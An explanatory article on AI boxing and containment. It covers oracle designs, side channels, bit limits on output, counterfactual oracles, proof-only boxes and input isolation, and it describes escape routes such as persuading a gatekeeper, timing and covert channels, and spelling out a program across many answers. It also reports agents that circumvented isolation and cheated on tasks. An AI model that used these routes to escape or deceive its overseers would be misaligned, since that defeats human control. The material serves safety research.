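# Containing an AI in a Restricted-Output Sandbox, and How Likely Containment Is to Succeed

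## What it means to box an AI, and what counts as escape

AI boxing means running an artificial intelligence on an isolated system, so that it can affect the outside world only through a narrow output such as typed answers to questions. Researchers also call this AI containment or AI confinement, and the three terms mostly mean the same thing. The purpose is to get useful work, such as a proof, a drug design or the cause of a software fault, from an AI whose aims its users do not trust. A working box would let the answers out and block every other effect. Researchers disagree about whether any box could do this with a very capable AI, partly because they use the same words for different things.

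### The parts of a box

The isolated system is called a *sandbox*. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a controlled environment that gives an untrusted program only essential permissions and usually blocks its access to the file system and the network. Its example is the Java applet, a small program that a web page could run inside a visitor's browser. The applet might draw a game on the page, but it could not normally open the visitor's documents.

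An *oracle* is an AI that may act only by answering questions. A chatbot that has no tools or web access and displays its text for someone to read comes close. An *agent* takes actions with tools, such as a coding assistant that edits files, installs packages and runs tests.

Information enters and leaves a box through channels. An *authorised channel* is one the designers intended, and any other is a *side channel*. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* gives a text terminal as an example of an authorised channel, and a processor's cooling fan as an example of a side channel, because an AI that controlled the fan could use it to signal. Side channels can also carry information into the box, much as the smell of the kitchen can tell a prisoner the time.

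The *gatekeeper* is the person who reads the AI's output and can release the AI or widen its access. In an office, this might be the system administrator who reads an AI assistant's reports and also has the password that would connect the assistant to the internet.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) combine these parts in the arrangement that most later discussion assumes. Their Oracle AI "does not act in the world except by answering questions". A person poses a question, a sealed machine works on it and returns an answer through one authorised channel, and the person decides what to do with the answer. If the seal holds, the AI can affect the world only through that decision. They considered this design because a system far above human ability would have great power to steer the future towards possibly flawed goals, and correcting the goals directly had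 proved harder than expected. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

Containment can fail if the AI gets through the barriers and interacts with the outside world, or if it convinces someone to let it out. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of the early debate took place, divides the problem the same way.

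### The confinement problem

Computer scientists were working on how to confine programs long before any AI was capable enough to need it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a service, which is a program owned by someone else. Tax software is a modern example. The service needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants to be certain that none of it reaches the service's owner. Access controls can't ensure this, because the service already has legitimate access to the data. Lampson also pointed out that a leak is harder to detect than poor work, because poor work produces wrong outputs and a leak generally leaves no sign.

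Lampson collected examples of leaks and sorted the channels into three classes. The first is storage that the service can write to and an outsider can read. The second is legitimate channels, such as the bill, which the owner has to see but whose exact amount could encode something about the customer. The third is covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information, such as the load a program puts on a shared computer.

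Total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought it "quite impractical". His alternative, which he called masking, lets the customer determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels, and the supervising system enforces this. For instance, the customer might compute the bill herself, so that the service could only accept or refuse the job. A customer willing to tolerate some leakage could instead limit how much a channel carries. Both approaches require finding all the channels first, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would do this for even a moderately complex system.

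Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) recast this as the AI confinement problem. Much of the analysis carries over, but masking does not carry over to the most important channel, the oracle's answers. A customer can work out what her bill should be, but if she could work out what the oracle's answer should be, she wouldn't need the oracle.

The program being confined has also changed. Lampson wanted to confine an arbitrary program, so in principle his standard covered a clever one. In practice, a designer in 1973 had to anticipate tricks that a human author had written into the code. A capable AI can search for leaks while it runs, including ones the designer didn't list.

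A boxed AI, however, may have nobody outside to leak to. The definition of a covert channel from NIST, a US government agency, requires two cooperating parties, and the owner of Lampson's service was waiting for its message. Signals from a fan are of little use if no one is listening. This is only partly reassuring, because many routes out of a box need no accomplice, and an AI may find accomplices inside the box. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to communicate with one another.

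Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting how much information leaks no longer limits harm once the confined program can reason about consequences. An ordinary program has no reason to leak a customer's credit score rather than any other part of her record, but a strategic one will choose the most damaging fact. If the sender and receiver already know which fact that is, the channel only needs to carry its value, which may be a single bit. A cap on leakage therefore shows that harm is limited only if we also know that the sender is not strategic, that the two parties lack the shared knowledge to settle on the damaging fact, or that the remaining capacity is too small even for that fact. An ordinary cap may be small enough when the harm is spread over thousands of bits of data, but the channel must be eliminated entirely when the harm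 depends on a single yes-or-no answer.

The argument is about programs that collude, which is different from an oracle answering an honest gatekeeper. But the gatekeeper also knows which answers matter, and a one-bit reply to the question "is it safe to connect this system?" can have large consequences.

### What a container for an AI has to do

Lampson's customer only wanted her data kept private. People who box an AI usually want to study it as well. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, wrote for researchers testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human-level ability at most intellectual tasks, whose powers and motives they do not yet know. Those researchers are in an awkward spot, because the tests that would show whether the AI is safe to test may themselves be unsafe. The paper sets six requirements for a container:

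- It prevents unintended inputs and outputs, from internet access down to information that persists between one test and the next.
- It protects logs and debugging data, so that researchers see the computation that took place and not a version the AI chose to show them.
- It supports reliable checks, including tripwires that shut the AI down, which the AI can neither remove nor inspect in detail.
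- It makes runs reproducible: the same inputs give the same result.
- It allows a secure reset that returns the hardware to a pristine state.
- It keeps simultaneous experiments from communicating with each other.

Only the first and last of these requirements concern leaks in Lampson's sense. The others protect the researchers' ability to know what happened and to start again. An air gap (physical disconnection from outside networks) removes some channels but does not protect the integrity of the test data or the hardware, so Babcock and colleagues do not consider it sufficient. In 2016 they knew of no available software that met all six requirements, though they believed existing techniques could do so with a few new components.

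They also separate mechanism from policy. The container enforces rules about whom the AI may communicate with and how, but the developers have to choose those rules, and the right choice depends on how intelligent they think the AI might be. According to the paper, an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence should not hold two-way conversations at all. Whether a message is authorised therefore depends on the policy, and the same message could count as normal operation in one laboratory and as a leak in another.

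### Narrow and broad containment

*Narrow containment* holds when the AI affects the outside world only through the authorised channel. *Broad containment* also requires that the AI's answers do not lead people to release it or to do serious harm on its behalf. An *escape* is any failure of narrow containment, or a release that the AI brought about through its answers. Three cases show where these definitions differ.

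If an AI sends data over a network it should not have access to, both narrow and broad containment have failed, but the cause can vary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disclosed four incidents in which a misconfiguration left a test environment open to the internet, so the box was never closed as its designers believed. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models circumvented controls meant to isolate them. Both kinds of incident count as escapes, but misconfigurations are evidence about how carefully people set boxes up, while circumvented controls are evidence about how well a closed box withstands attack.

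An AI could also escape by persuading its operator to connect it. In role-plays that LessWrong describes, people playing a boxed AI persuaded people playing the guard to release them many times, though not every time. Until the operator plugs in the cable, the AI has only answered questions, and an engineer looking for leaks would find none. Narrow containment holds until the release, but broad containment fails. The release counts as an escape even though the operator had the power to authorise the connection, because the definition includes any release that the AI's answers brought about.

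In the last case, the AI stays inside and causes harm through its answer. For example, it might supply a design with a hidden flaw, which engineers build in good faith, and the resulting harm serves the AI's ends. This is not an escape, because nobody released anything and no data took a forbidden route, but broad containment has still failed. The words "on its behalf" exclude cases where a user intended harm from the start and got an accurate answer. Those cases are misuse, which is possible even with a perfectly obedient oracle.

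| Case | Narrow containment | Broad containment | Escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends data over a forbidden network | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| Talks its operator into connecting it | Holds until the release | Fails | Yes |
| Stays inside; its answer does harm on its behalf | Holds | Fails | No |

The definitions nest. Broad containment implies that there was no escape, and the absence of an escape implies narrow containment. For any given AI and box, therefore,

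P(broad containment) ≤ P(no escape) ≤ P(narrow containment).

The success rate of containment can vary widely with the definition of escape. Suppose that of 100 boxed systems, 5 leak, another 10 persuade someone to release them, and another 10 stay in the box but use their answers to cause serious harm. The success rate is 95% if only leaks count as escape, 85% if persuasion also counts, and 75% if harmful answers count too.

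### Five things to fix before asking for a number

A question about "the probability of containment" can't be answered until five things are specified, one of which is what counts as success.

Another factor is how capable the AI is, and at what. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, divide capability into six abilities, using a list from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Different abilities threaten different parts of the containment, which a single measure of intelligence would not show. An AI strong in planning and hacking threatens the software. One that is also strong in technology research might find unexpected side channels, and one strong in social manipulation threatens the gatekeeper.

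Whether the AI has a reason to get out matters as much. A highly capable system with no use for the outside world might not leave even if it could. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues predicted on theoretical grounds that many different goals would give an AI a reason to leave. They expected that an AI that knows it is being tested will probably aim to pass, to control the test environment, and to have influence beyond it. The 2017 guidelines add that even if the thesis behind this prediction is false, it may still serve as an upper bound on how hard containment could be. An AI can also have a reason to get out without valuing freedom for its own sake. OpenAI said that a primary driver of its July incident was agents' attempts to cheat on their assigned tasks by looking up solutions online.

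A description of the box should include what its designers assumed, which varies between systems. *Kairos* (2026) treats an agent's model, tools, memory and processes as one unit that may be fully hostile, and routes every outside effect through a small set of supervised channels. Its guarantees assume that no other channels exist, but whether they do is very nearly what someone asking about narrow containment wants to know. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox for code that agents run on a developer's machine, trusts the core of the operating system and does not cover side channels or flaws in that core. These are reasonable engineering choices, but how well either system performs within its assumptions is little evidence of how well it would contain an AI able to attack those assumptions.

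Babcock and colleagues distinguish light containment, such as firewalls and virtual machines, which developers will tolerate in daily use, from heavy containment, which has strong theoretical backing but severely limits the AI's usefulness. Restricting output to a few yes-or-no answers is heavy containment. They expected competition between laboratories to make heavy containment impractical, so companies may not build the kind of box that theorists have in mind.

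Finally, the chance of success depends on exposure, meaning how long and how often people use the box. If each question carries an independent chance *p* of an escape, the chance of getting through *n* questions without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in ten thousand, the chance of no escape is 99.99% for one question, about 90% for a thousand, and about 37% for ten thousand. But the risks may not be independent. If the danger lies in one flaw that 1% of boxes have and that the AI will eventually find, heavy use lowers the chance of success towards 99% but no further. The two models give similar estimates for one question but very different ones for a year of use.

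Some published verdicts on boxing sound opposed but are compatible because they answer different questions. LessWrong's entry holds that boxing an AGI is unlikely to work in the long term, mainly because a superintelligence could persuade someone to free it. That verdict concerns a very capable AI contained for a long time, and it counts persuading the gatekeeper as escape. The 2017 guidelines agree that containment is no long-term solution. Babcock and colleagues expect the tools of computer security to substantially reduce the risk of an AI hacking its way to the internet while people test it, a claim that covers only one escape route over a limited period.

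## How much a restricted output can carry

The most direct way to strengthen containment is to reduce the number of bits the AI can send through its authorised channel. An oracle that writes essays can tell its gatekeeper almost anything, while one that answers only yes or no can convey very little. Restricting the number of bits sets a firm limit on some dangers but does not limit others.

### Counting bits

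One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives, such as a coin toss. Each further bit doubles the number of possible messages, so *n* bits can select one of 2^*n* messages. Twenty yes/no answers can select one of 2^20, or 1,048,576, messages. A page of English has around 3,000 characters. English is so predictable that each character may carry little more than one bit, but the page still carries thousands of bits.

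| What leaves the box | Example | Most that one answer can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | A one-page report | Thousands of bits |
| A number | A price forecast that fills 64 bits of memory | 64 bits |
| A choice from a prepared list | One of 32 companies | 5 bits |
| Yes or no | "Will this bridge hold?" | 1 bit |
| A verdict on a formal proof | A simple program prints 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not | 1 bit, and the AI cannot get a 1 for a false statement |

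These limits hold only if the format is strict. A number with no cap on its digits can encode a whole book. A yes-or-no oracle that can also stay silent has a third possible output. If people can see how long the oracle takes to reply, the delay is a side channel, and a thousand distinguishable delays add about ten bits to a one-bit answer. A careful designer would round the number, require a reply, and release it at a fixed time.

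A bit limit restricts what the AI can specify. With twenty bits, it can at most select one of about a million programs that its readers have already prepared; it can't transmit a 10,000-bit program that nobody outside has. But the limit doesn't restrict what readers do with the answer. A one-bit reply about whether to connect a system can matter a great deal if its readers have already made a large plan for each answer, so keeping the answer short doesn't make a dangerous question safe to ask.

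### An oracle that gains most by escaping

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for designs that would stay safe under very pessimistic assumptions. They took narrow containment for granted. They also treated the AI as arbitrarily intelligent, so they didn't have to estimate how good it might be at manipulating people.

Their formal model is a small Markov decision process, which describes the states a system can be in, the actions available to it and the reward for each action. The oracle begins in a start state, just after someone asks it a question, and chooses one output from the set {*o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *e*}. Most outputs end the episode. The output *e* eventually leads people to release the oracle, and it brings the highest possible reward. The model includes at least one such output but doesn't define what it is. An oracle that maximises reward will choose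 *e* every time, however useful its other answers are.

A designer can fix this either by making *e* worthless to the oracle or by removing *e* from the options it can choose from. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a design for each approach.

### The counterfactual oracle

Suppose the operators always switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer. The oracle then gains nothing by manipulating readers, but it also gains nothing by being right. The counterfactual oracle gets around this by hiding a few answers from people altogether and rewarding only those. It works as follows:

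1. Someone asks for the value of *F*, a quantity that an automatic system can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives its forecast, *o*.
3. With some small probability, an *erasure* occurs.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and only then do people read *o*.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads *o*. An automatic system waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

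The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports what it really expects. The negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², is one example. If *m* is the value the oracle expects *F* to have when nobody reads the forecast, its expected score in an erasure is

−Var(*F*) − (*m* − *o*)².

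The oracle controls only the second term, so it does best by answering *o* = *m*. A manipulative answer would work only if someone read it, and the reward is already fixed at zero whenever someone does.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the scheme on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A forecast the public could see partly fulfilled itself, because the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company was on course to make 6 and the public forecast was 6, it made 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of public forecasts would do best to predict 10.5 for this company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual network had no incentive to do this because it learned only from erasures, when its forecasts were hidden. Its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public ones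 did not, because it was predicting what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. People who use such an oracle have to accept this inaccuracy wherever answers affect events. The experiment shows that the reward can teach a network the intended target, but it is not evidence of how a capable AI would behave, because this network could only forecast.

The incentive to manipulate disappears only if the automatic judge resists manipulation and the oracle cannot influence whether an erasure occurs. In an erasure the answer goes to the judge, so an oracle that could corrupt the judge could get the top score. With squared error, the best possible score is zero and every other score is negative, so an oracle that could make erasures rarer would gain by doing so.

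People also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expects them to, its forecast will describe a world in which they read the second oracle's answer, which brings back the influence that the design was meant to remove. The questions must have answers that people can measure. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment without having seen the oracle's opinion.

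The counterfactual design depends most on the assumption that the AI cares about nothing except this reward. In the original model, the AI gets the most reward by escaping, and the counterfactual design works by reducing the reward for escape to zero. If training has given an AI some other goal that escape would serve, a reward of zero won't deter it. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by definition because they model the oracle as a reward maximiser, but developers of a real system would have to show that it has no such goal.

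### The low-bandwidth oracle

Limiting an oracle's bandwidth removes its means of escape but does not reduce what it would gain by escaping. The designers make a list *L* of answers they believe are harmless, and the oracle must choose one. At the extreme, *L* contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the designers could estimate *K*, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and permit only messages shorter than *K*.

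This design can handle questions that the counterfactual oracle can't, because people see every answer and can judge it by what follows. Suppose *L* is a list of shares and the question is which will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

*R* = (|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of shares and *r* is the rank of the oracle's choice. With five shares, naming the best earns 1, the third best earns 0.5 and the worst earns 0. The judgement can even be subjective. A funder choosing among research projects could fund the oracle's pick along with a random one, and reward the oracle according to how much better its pick turned out.

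Safety depends on people who may be far less capable than the oracle knowing that no item on the list would lead to a release. This is plausible for a bare yes or no, which Armstrong and O'Rourke think is highly unlikely to free anything. It becomes less plausible as the list grows, because *K* is a guess.

Even if no answer on the list would help the oracle escape, a milder kind of manipulation is still possible. The oracle may be able to make an answer true by giving it, as when investors buy a share because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, and an oracle could exploit them without leaving its box.

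Harmless answers can also add up to a harmful one. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which take 10 bits to express. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each oracle has 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. Unless people can verify the first half and settle its reward before they run the second oracle, each oracle might supply half of a message that gets them both released. A single oracle that optimizes its total reward over many questions could do the same across its answers, so the design also requires *episodic* reward, meaning that the oracle optimizes only the reward for its current answer.

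### Many questions to a yes/no oracle

Some people argue that even a yes/no oracle would become dangerous if people used it for long enough, because the information in its answers adds up. The oracle, they argue, would answer truthfully until its users trusted it, and meanwhile work out the procedure that would best serve its own aims. Any such procedure is a finite set of instructions, so a series of yes/no answers can spell it out in binary. The users would end up carrying out the procedure because they couldn't see where the answers were leading.

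Enough yes/no answers can spell out a program of any length, but the time this takes depends on how quickly users ask questions. At twenty questions a day, an 8,000-bit program would take 400 days and a one-megabyte program about 1,100 years. Users in a hurry would automate the questions, and at a thousand a second the megabyte would take a little over two hours. A yes/no format therefore restricts very little unless the number of questions is also capped.

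The other steps need more support. An oracle can spell out a program only if someone asks for the program's bits, and people rarely ask "is the first bit 1?" by accident. Someone who badly wants a design from a yes/no oracle might ask for it bit by bit, but would be deliberately giving up the protection. Otherwise the oracle has to influence people through its answers to ordinary questions, and each answer must pass as true. It can steer people most when each question depends on the previous answer, because its answers then affect what they ask next. If people write all the questions in advance, the oracle can still lie but can't change what they ask.

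The argument also holds only if the oracle has aims that extend beyond a single question. The benefits of building trust come later, so an oracle with truly episodic reward has no reason to do it. Operators could also reset the system after every answer, although identical copies might each arrive at the same plan. People would also have to act on instructions they don't understand, and whether they would depends partly on how easily an AI can persuade them.

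Designers still need to limit the total number of bits the oracle outputs over its whole period of use, because a limit on each answer isn't enough. The argument does not show that a short, fixed series of questions with checkable answers would be dangerous.

### Chalmers's dilemma

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered the extreme case of restricted output, an AI created inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He concluded that such a world would be impossible, or at least pointless. A useful AI must have some effect on us. At the very least someone has to observe it, which already lets information out. The observers could presumably also give the AI wider access, and Chalmers thought that an AI far beyond human intelligence would be able to make them do it. He still favoured virtual worlds for early, less capable systems, as almost certainly safer than giving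 them bodies.

In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his original article, Chalmers returned to the point while discussing superintelligent beings that run simulated universes. He thought the greatest danger of leakage came from simulations that someone observes. Beings who ran millions of simulations unobserved, and only gathered statistics at the end, might be able to make them fairly safe. He also praised Yampolskiy's analysis of confinement, but doubted that an AI should stay confined when there is reason to believe it is benign. He thought someone would probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

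The statistics at the end are also an output, though a narrow one. The dilemma is strongest when the choice is between no output and any output at all, whatever its size. When the output can be limited, the important measure is how much useful information it carries for each bit the AI is free to choose, and some valuable answers take only one bit.

### Output limited to checkable proofs

A formal proof is a strong candidate for such an answer. Its language is exact enough for a simple program to check every step, so no one needs to understand the proof or trust its author to verify it.

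Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an entry by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, reaches this design through a dialogue in which Alice keeps tightening a box and Bob keeps finding problems with it. She starts with a computer sealed on the Moon with a single radio link, adds three layers of simulation, and then limits the answers to a few bits with controlled timing. Bob replies that if the AI's goals are wrong, even a choice between two policies could steer the future towards a hostile AI. In Alice's last version, people choose the theorems in advance and the AI submits proofs from the standard axioms of set theory. A verifier outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob says this "might actually work" but that "unfortunately it's now useless".

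This box gives the AI less freedom than a yes/no oracle does, because an oracle can lie. If the checker is sound and the axioms are consistent, a false statement has no valid proof, so the AI gets a 0 whatever it submits. If the statement has a proof, the AI's only choice is whether to supply one or withhold it. That is why even people who think most real domains are too rich to bound tend to make an exception for this one. A 0 means only that the checker received no valid proof, not that the statement is false.

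According to a comment in Arbital's entry, people could extract a full solution from a system that only reports whether a solution exists. They would ask whether there is a solution that starts with 1, then narrow it down digit by digit. If the problem has many solutions and the AI may decline to answer, it can influence which one they find by withholding answers.

Bob sets a very high bar for usefulness. He wants an AI that could make the world safe from other dangerous AIs, and a list of proved theorems wouldn't do that. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Bob answers that having an AI prove theorems would save his own field, the theory of safe AI, perhaps a week or a month, because most of the work is thinking up the theorems. If the AI were allowed to propose theorems, it would again have a rich channel for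 influencing the design of future AIs.

The box is quite useful by ordinary standards. A reliable 1 for the Riemann hypothesis would be worth a great deal to mathematicians, and a proof that a human-written program meets its specification would also be very valuable. Proof-only output therefore answers Chalmers in part, because something valuable gets out and the AI has almost no control over what it is. But the box can't deliver a drug design, a diagnosis or advice, which are most of what people want from an oracle.

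### The computer-checked proofs of 2026

Alice's example has since come true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. If each line carried only ten bits, the files would hold about 170 million bits, while a checker's verdict on whether the proof is valid takes one bit.

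Yudkowsky took the result as a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as expecting the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. A narrow output would limit what the AI could do with that ability but would not remove it.

The checks on the proof show that people using a verifier in a proof-only box would first have to confirm that the theorem is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, warns that AI-generated Lean code needs tests before anyone relies on it. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers in October, many with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes the blog's finding that in about 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it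 did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have thought the main theorem had been checked. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers put the standard statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

The checker also has to be sound. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports a short spike of bugs in Lean's core checker and in others during 2026, after AI models had become good at finding them. Some people wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug to avoid doing the real proof. Breitner calls this theoretical, since he has not seen an agent try it unasked. He still thought the real fix was a checker with a proof of its own correctness, and he built one. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the joint statement that certified the result, lists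 his checker among several that accepted the proof.

Lean files can contain code that runs during compilation. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checkers on an inert export of the proof, which kept the checkers out of reach of any malicious code in the source files. But making that export required compiling the source files, which dozens of people did. With a proof-only box, this compilation would have to happen inside the box.

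None of these AI systems worked under the restrictions in Arbital's dialogue. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) relays a report that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he credits the model with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude was therefore giving ideas to a person, the rich channel that Bob objected to. OpenAI's models produced whole papers for people to read.

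The nearest case to a theorem fixed in advance is Fermat's Last Theorem, which an internal Anthropic model formalised in September. Mathematicians had known the statement for centuries and had a proof to follow. But Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes the model's output as a public repository that develops large areas of number theory and that people could read in full.

Rubinstein also used an AI, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, to run his check of the Riemann proof. This hardly weakens the case for the theorem, because many other people repeated the checks with different tools. But letting a related model run the verifier would be a serious flaw in a sandbox meant to contain an untrusted AI.

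Mathematicians also wanted more than a verdict. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein had used three AI systems to help him write a 265-page working guide to the proof.

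## What the AI can learn and touch from inside

Designers can restrict the information that reaches an AI as well as what it can send out. An AI needs to know something about people to manipulate its operators, and something about computers to attack the machine it runs on. Without this knowledge, it would have very little to plan with, however intelligent it was. To keep an AI this ignorant, designers would have to control the data it receives and stop it from sensing its hardware.

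### Why a program cannot see out

In the 2022 forum post *Side-channels*, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) argued that side channels into a computation are much easier to close than side channels out of it. Someone near a running computer can measure its sound, magnetic fields and timing with any instrument they like, while a program inside it has only the instruments its designers provide.

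| Position | Ways to learn about the other side | Ways to affect the other side |
|---|---|---|
| A person outside the computation | Any physical instrument, such as a microphone | Any physical tool, such as electrodes on the memory |
| An AI inside a purely mathematical computation | Only the inputs it receives | Only its output, and how hard that output is to compute |

The argument runs as follows:

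1. The designers train the AI only on inputs that would be just as likely in a very different universe. In davidad's example, octopus-like minds made of organosilicon built the AI, and atoms obey the Bohr model, an early and mistaken picture of the atom.
2. The computation is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result. The AI gets no clock, network access or source of randomness, and the memory corrects its own errors.
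3. If the machine computes a deterministic function correctly, the inputs alone fix the result. Nothing about the processor, the building or the people in it can make a difference.
4. The AI therefore can't learn any particular facts about, say, human psychology or virology.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change beliefs, shows why the first premise matters. Suppose the AI is comparing two hypotheses, that humans built it (*H*) and that octopuses did (*O*). After it receives an input *x*, the odds become

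P(*H* | *x*) / P(*O* | *x*) = [P(*H*) / P(*O*)] × [P(*x* | *H*) / P(*x* | *O*)].

The first premise makes the last fraction equal to 1, so the odds don't change. More intelligence doesn't help, because even a perfect reasoner would get this result. The second premise ensures that the AI receives nothing besides *x*. If it could also read a clock, the reading would add another fraction, which might be far from 1. Under both premises, the AI could still imagine humans, along with every other possible designer, but it would have no evidence that favoured them.

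davidad's main example is Go learned by self-play. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the AI safety group FAR.AI, describes how this works in KataGo, a superhuman Go program: a neural network proposes moves and judges positions, and it improves by playing against itself. The training needs the rules of the game but no facts about the world in which people play it. Random variation between games isn't a problem, because a program can compute a random-looking sequence from a fixed starting number and get the same sequence every time. The rules do give a little away, since people chose the 19-by-19 board, but this is no help in manipulating anyone. davidad thinks this may be why many people feel sure that a Go program would never kill them, however strong it became.

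His second example is a Newtonian physics simulator filled with semi-rigid objects of random shapes. It would be more useful to engineers but riskier, because the AI would learn some real mechanics.

### Whether real hardware can meet the conditions

Commenters on davidad's post raised problems with both premises. Computers round their numbers, and the rounding errors in a long sum depend on how the machine divided up the work. Even a deterministic program can therefore reveal something about the processor, and each convention for storing fractions reveals a few more bits of information. The program's own code is in effect another input that has to pass the octopus test. davidad thought most of these conventions were natural enough that alien engineers would share them, and proposed filtering out details that vary between manufacturers.

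Another commenter called the argument somewhat circular. Outside information can enter a fixed computation only through something nondeterministic, so the conclusion follows if designers remove all nondeterminism. That is fair, but real hardware may not be able to run a program this way. Known processor flaws have let code on a web page read data from outside its sandbox. davidad replied that such attacks need a timer or something similar, which his sandbox would not supply. The commenter still worried that an undiscovered flaw could serve as a crude clock.

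The best evidence for davidad's view is that blockchains run programs, called smart contracts, that must give identical results on every computer in the network. He accepted that neural networks would take more effort, because training them uses many graphics processors at once, and that an off-the-shelf sandbox would not be enough. He still thought a laboratory that cared could do it with no noticeable loss of speed, but he didn't expect any to do so by default.

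### The claim that boxing is "surprisingly easy"

On 25 December 2022, a LessWrong user took the argument further in *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*. The post assigns zero probability to a sandboxed AI learning anything its designers didn't give it. In the comments, the user concluded that such a sandbox could hold an AI "no matter how powerful", with little or no loss in performance.

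Some hardware errors remain even after designers have removed every other source of nondeterminism. For example, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. The post also argues that the AI would get no usable information from these errors, because they are random and, according to the No Free Lunch theorem, nobody can learn anything from entirely random data.

This step doesn't show that the AI can learn nothing. The theorem concerns a learner for whom every possible pattern is equally likely, but a random event can still be informative if it is more likely under one hypothesis than another. For example, a Geiger counter clicks at random, but you can use the clicks to detect that a rock is radioactive. One commenter imagined a sandboxed AI that can do arithmetic but doesn't know how the machine stores numbers. If a cosmic ray changes one number into another, the AI learns that the two differ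 by a single bit in memory, which is a small clue about the hardware.

Random memory errors would give the AI some information, but a negligible amount. davidad cited a study of large computing clusters that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and he estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took one to three million device-hours. Those figures imply between 0.0002 and 0.06 faults in the whole run. A run a hundred times longer would have between 0.02 and 6, and an AI could learn almost nothing about people from a few flipped bits. Flaws that a program can trigger on purpose are a more serious concern, because they needn't be rare or random. Physical effects that the designers never modelled are a separate problem.

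The post also moves too quickly from "the AI can't learn about us" to "the AI can't get out". davidad's argument covers only the first claim. He noted that if the output reaches human minds, it could have cascading effects that are hard to avoid or even notice. An AI might also try a plan on the mere chance that designers of some kind exist. It would have to guess what they were like, which makes success much less likely but not impossible.

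### How much an AI could infer from very little

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is a warning against assuming that a small input must be safe. The people of Earth represent a boxed AI, and the creatures simulating them represent us. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one per second, in a pattern that forms a grid of 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte. Another grid arrives every ten years. From the first few, physicists work out that they are looking at objects in an unfamiliar space, and then how those objects move. Much later they conclude that their universe is a simulation run by tentacled creatures who are not very intelligent. They work out the creatures' psychology, talk their way onto the creatures' internet and take over. By then, only three days have passed for the creatures since they began speaking to the people in the simulation.

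Yudkowsky argues that humans, including Einstein, use only a tiny part of the information in what they see. In theory, one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so millions of bits allow millions of halvings. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

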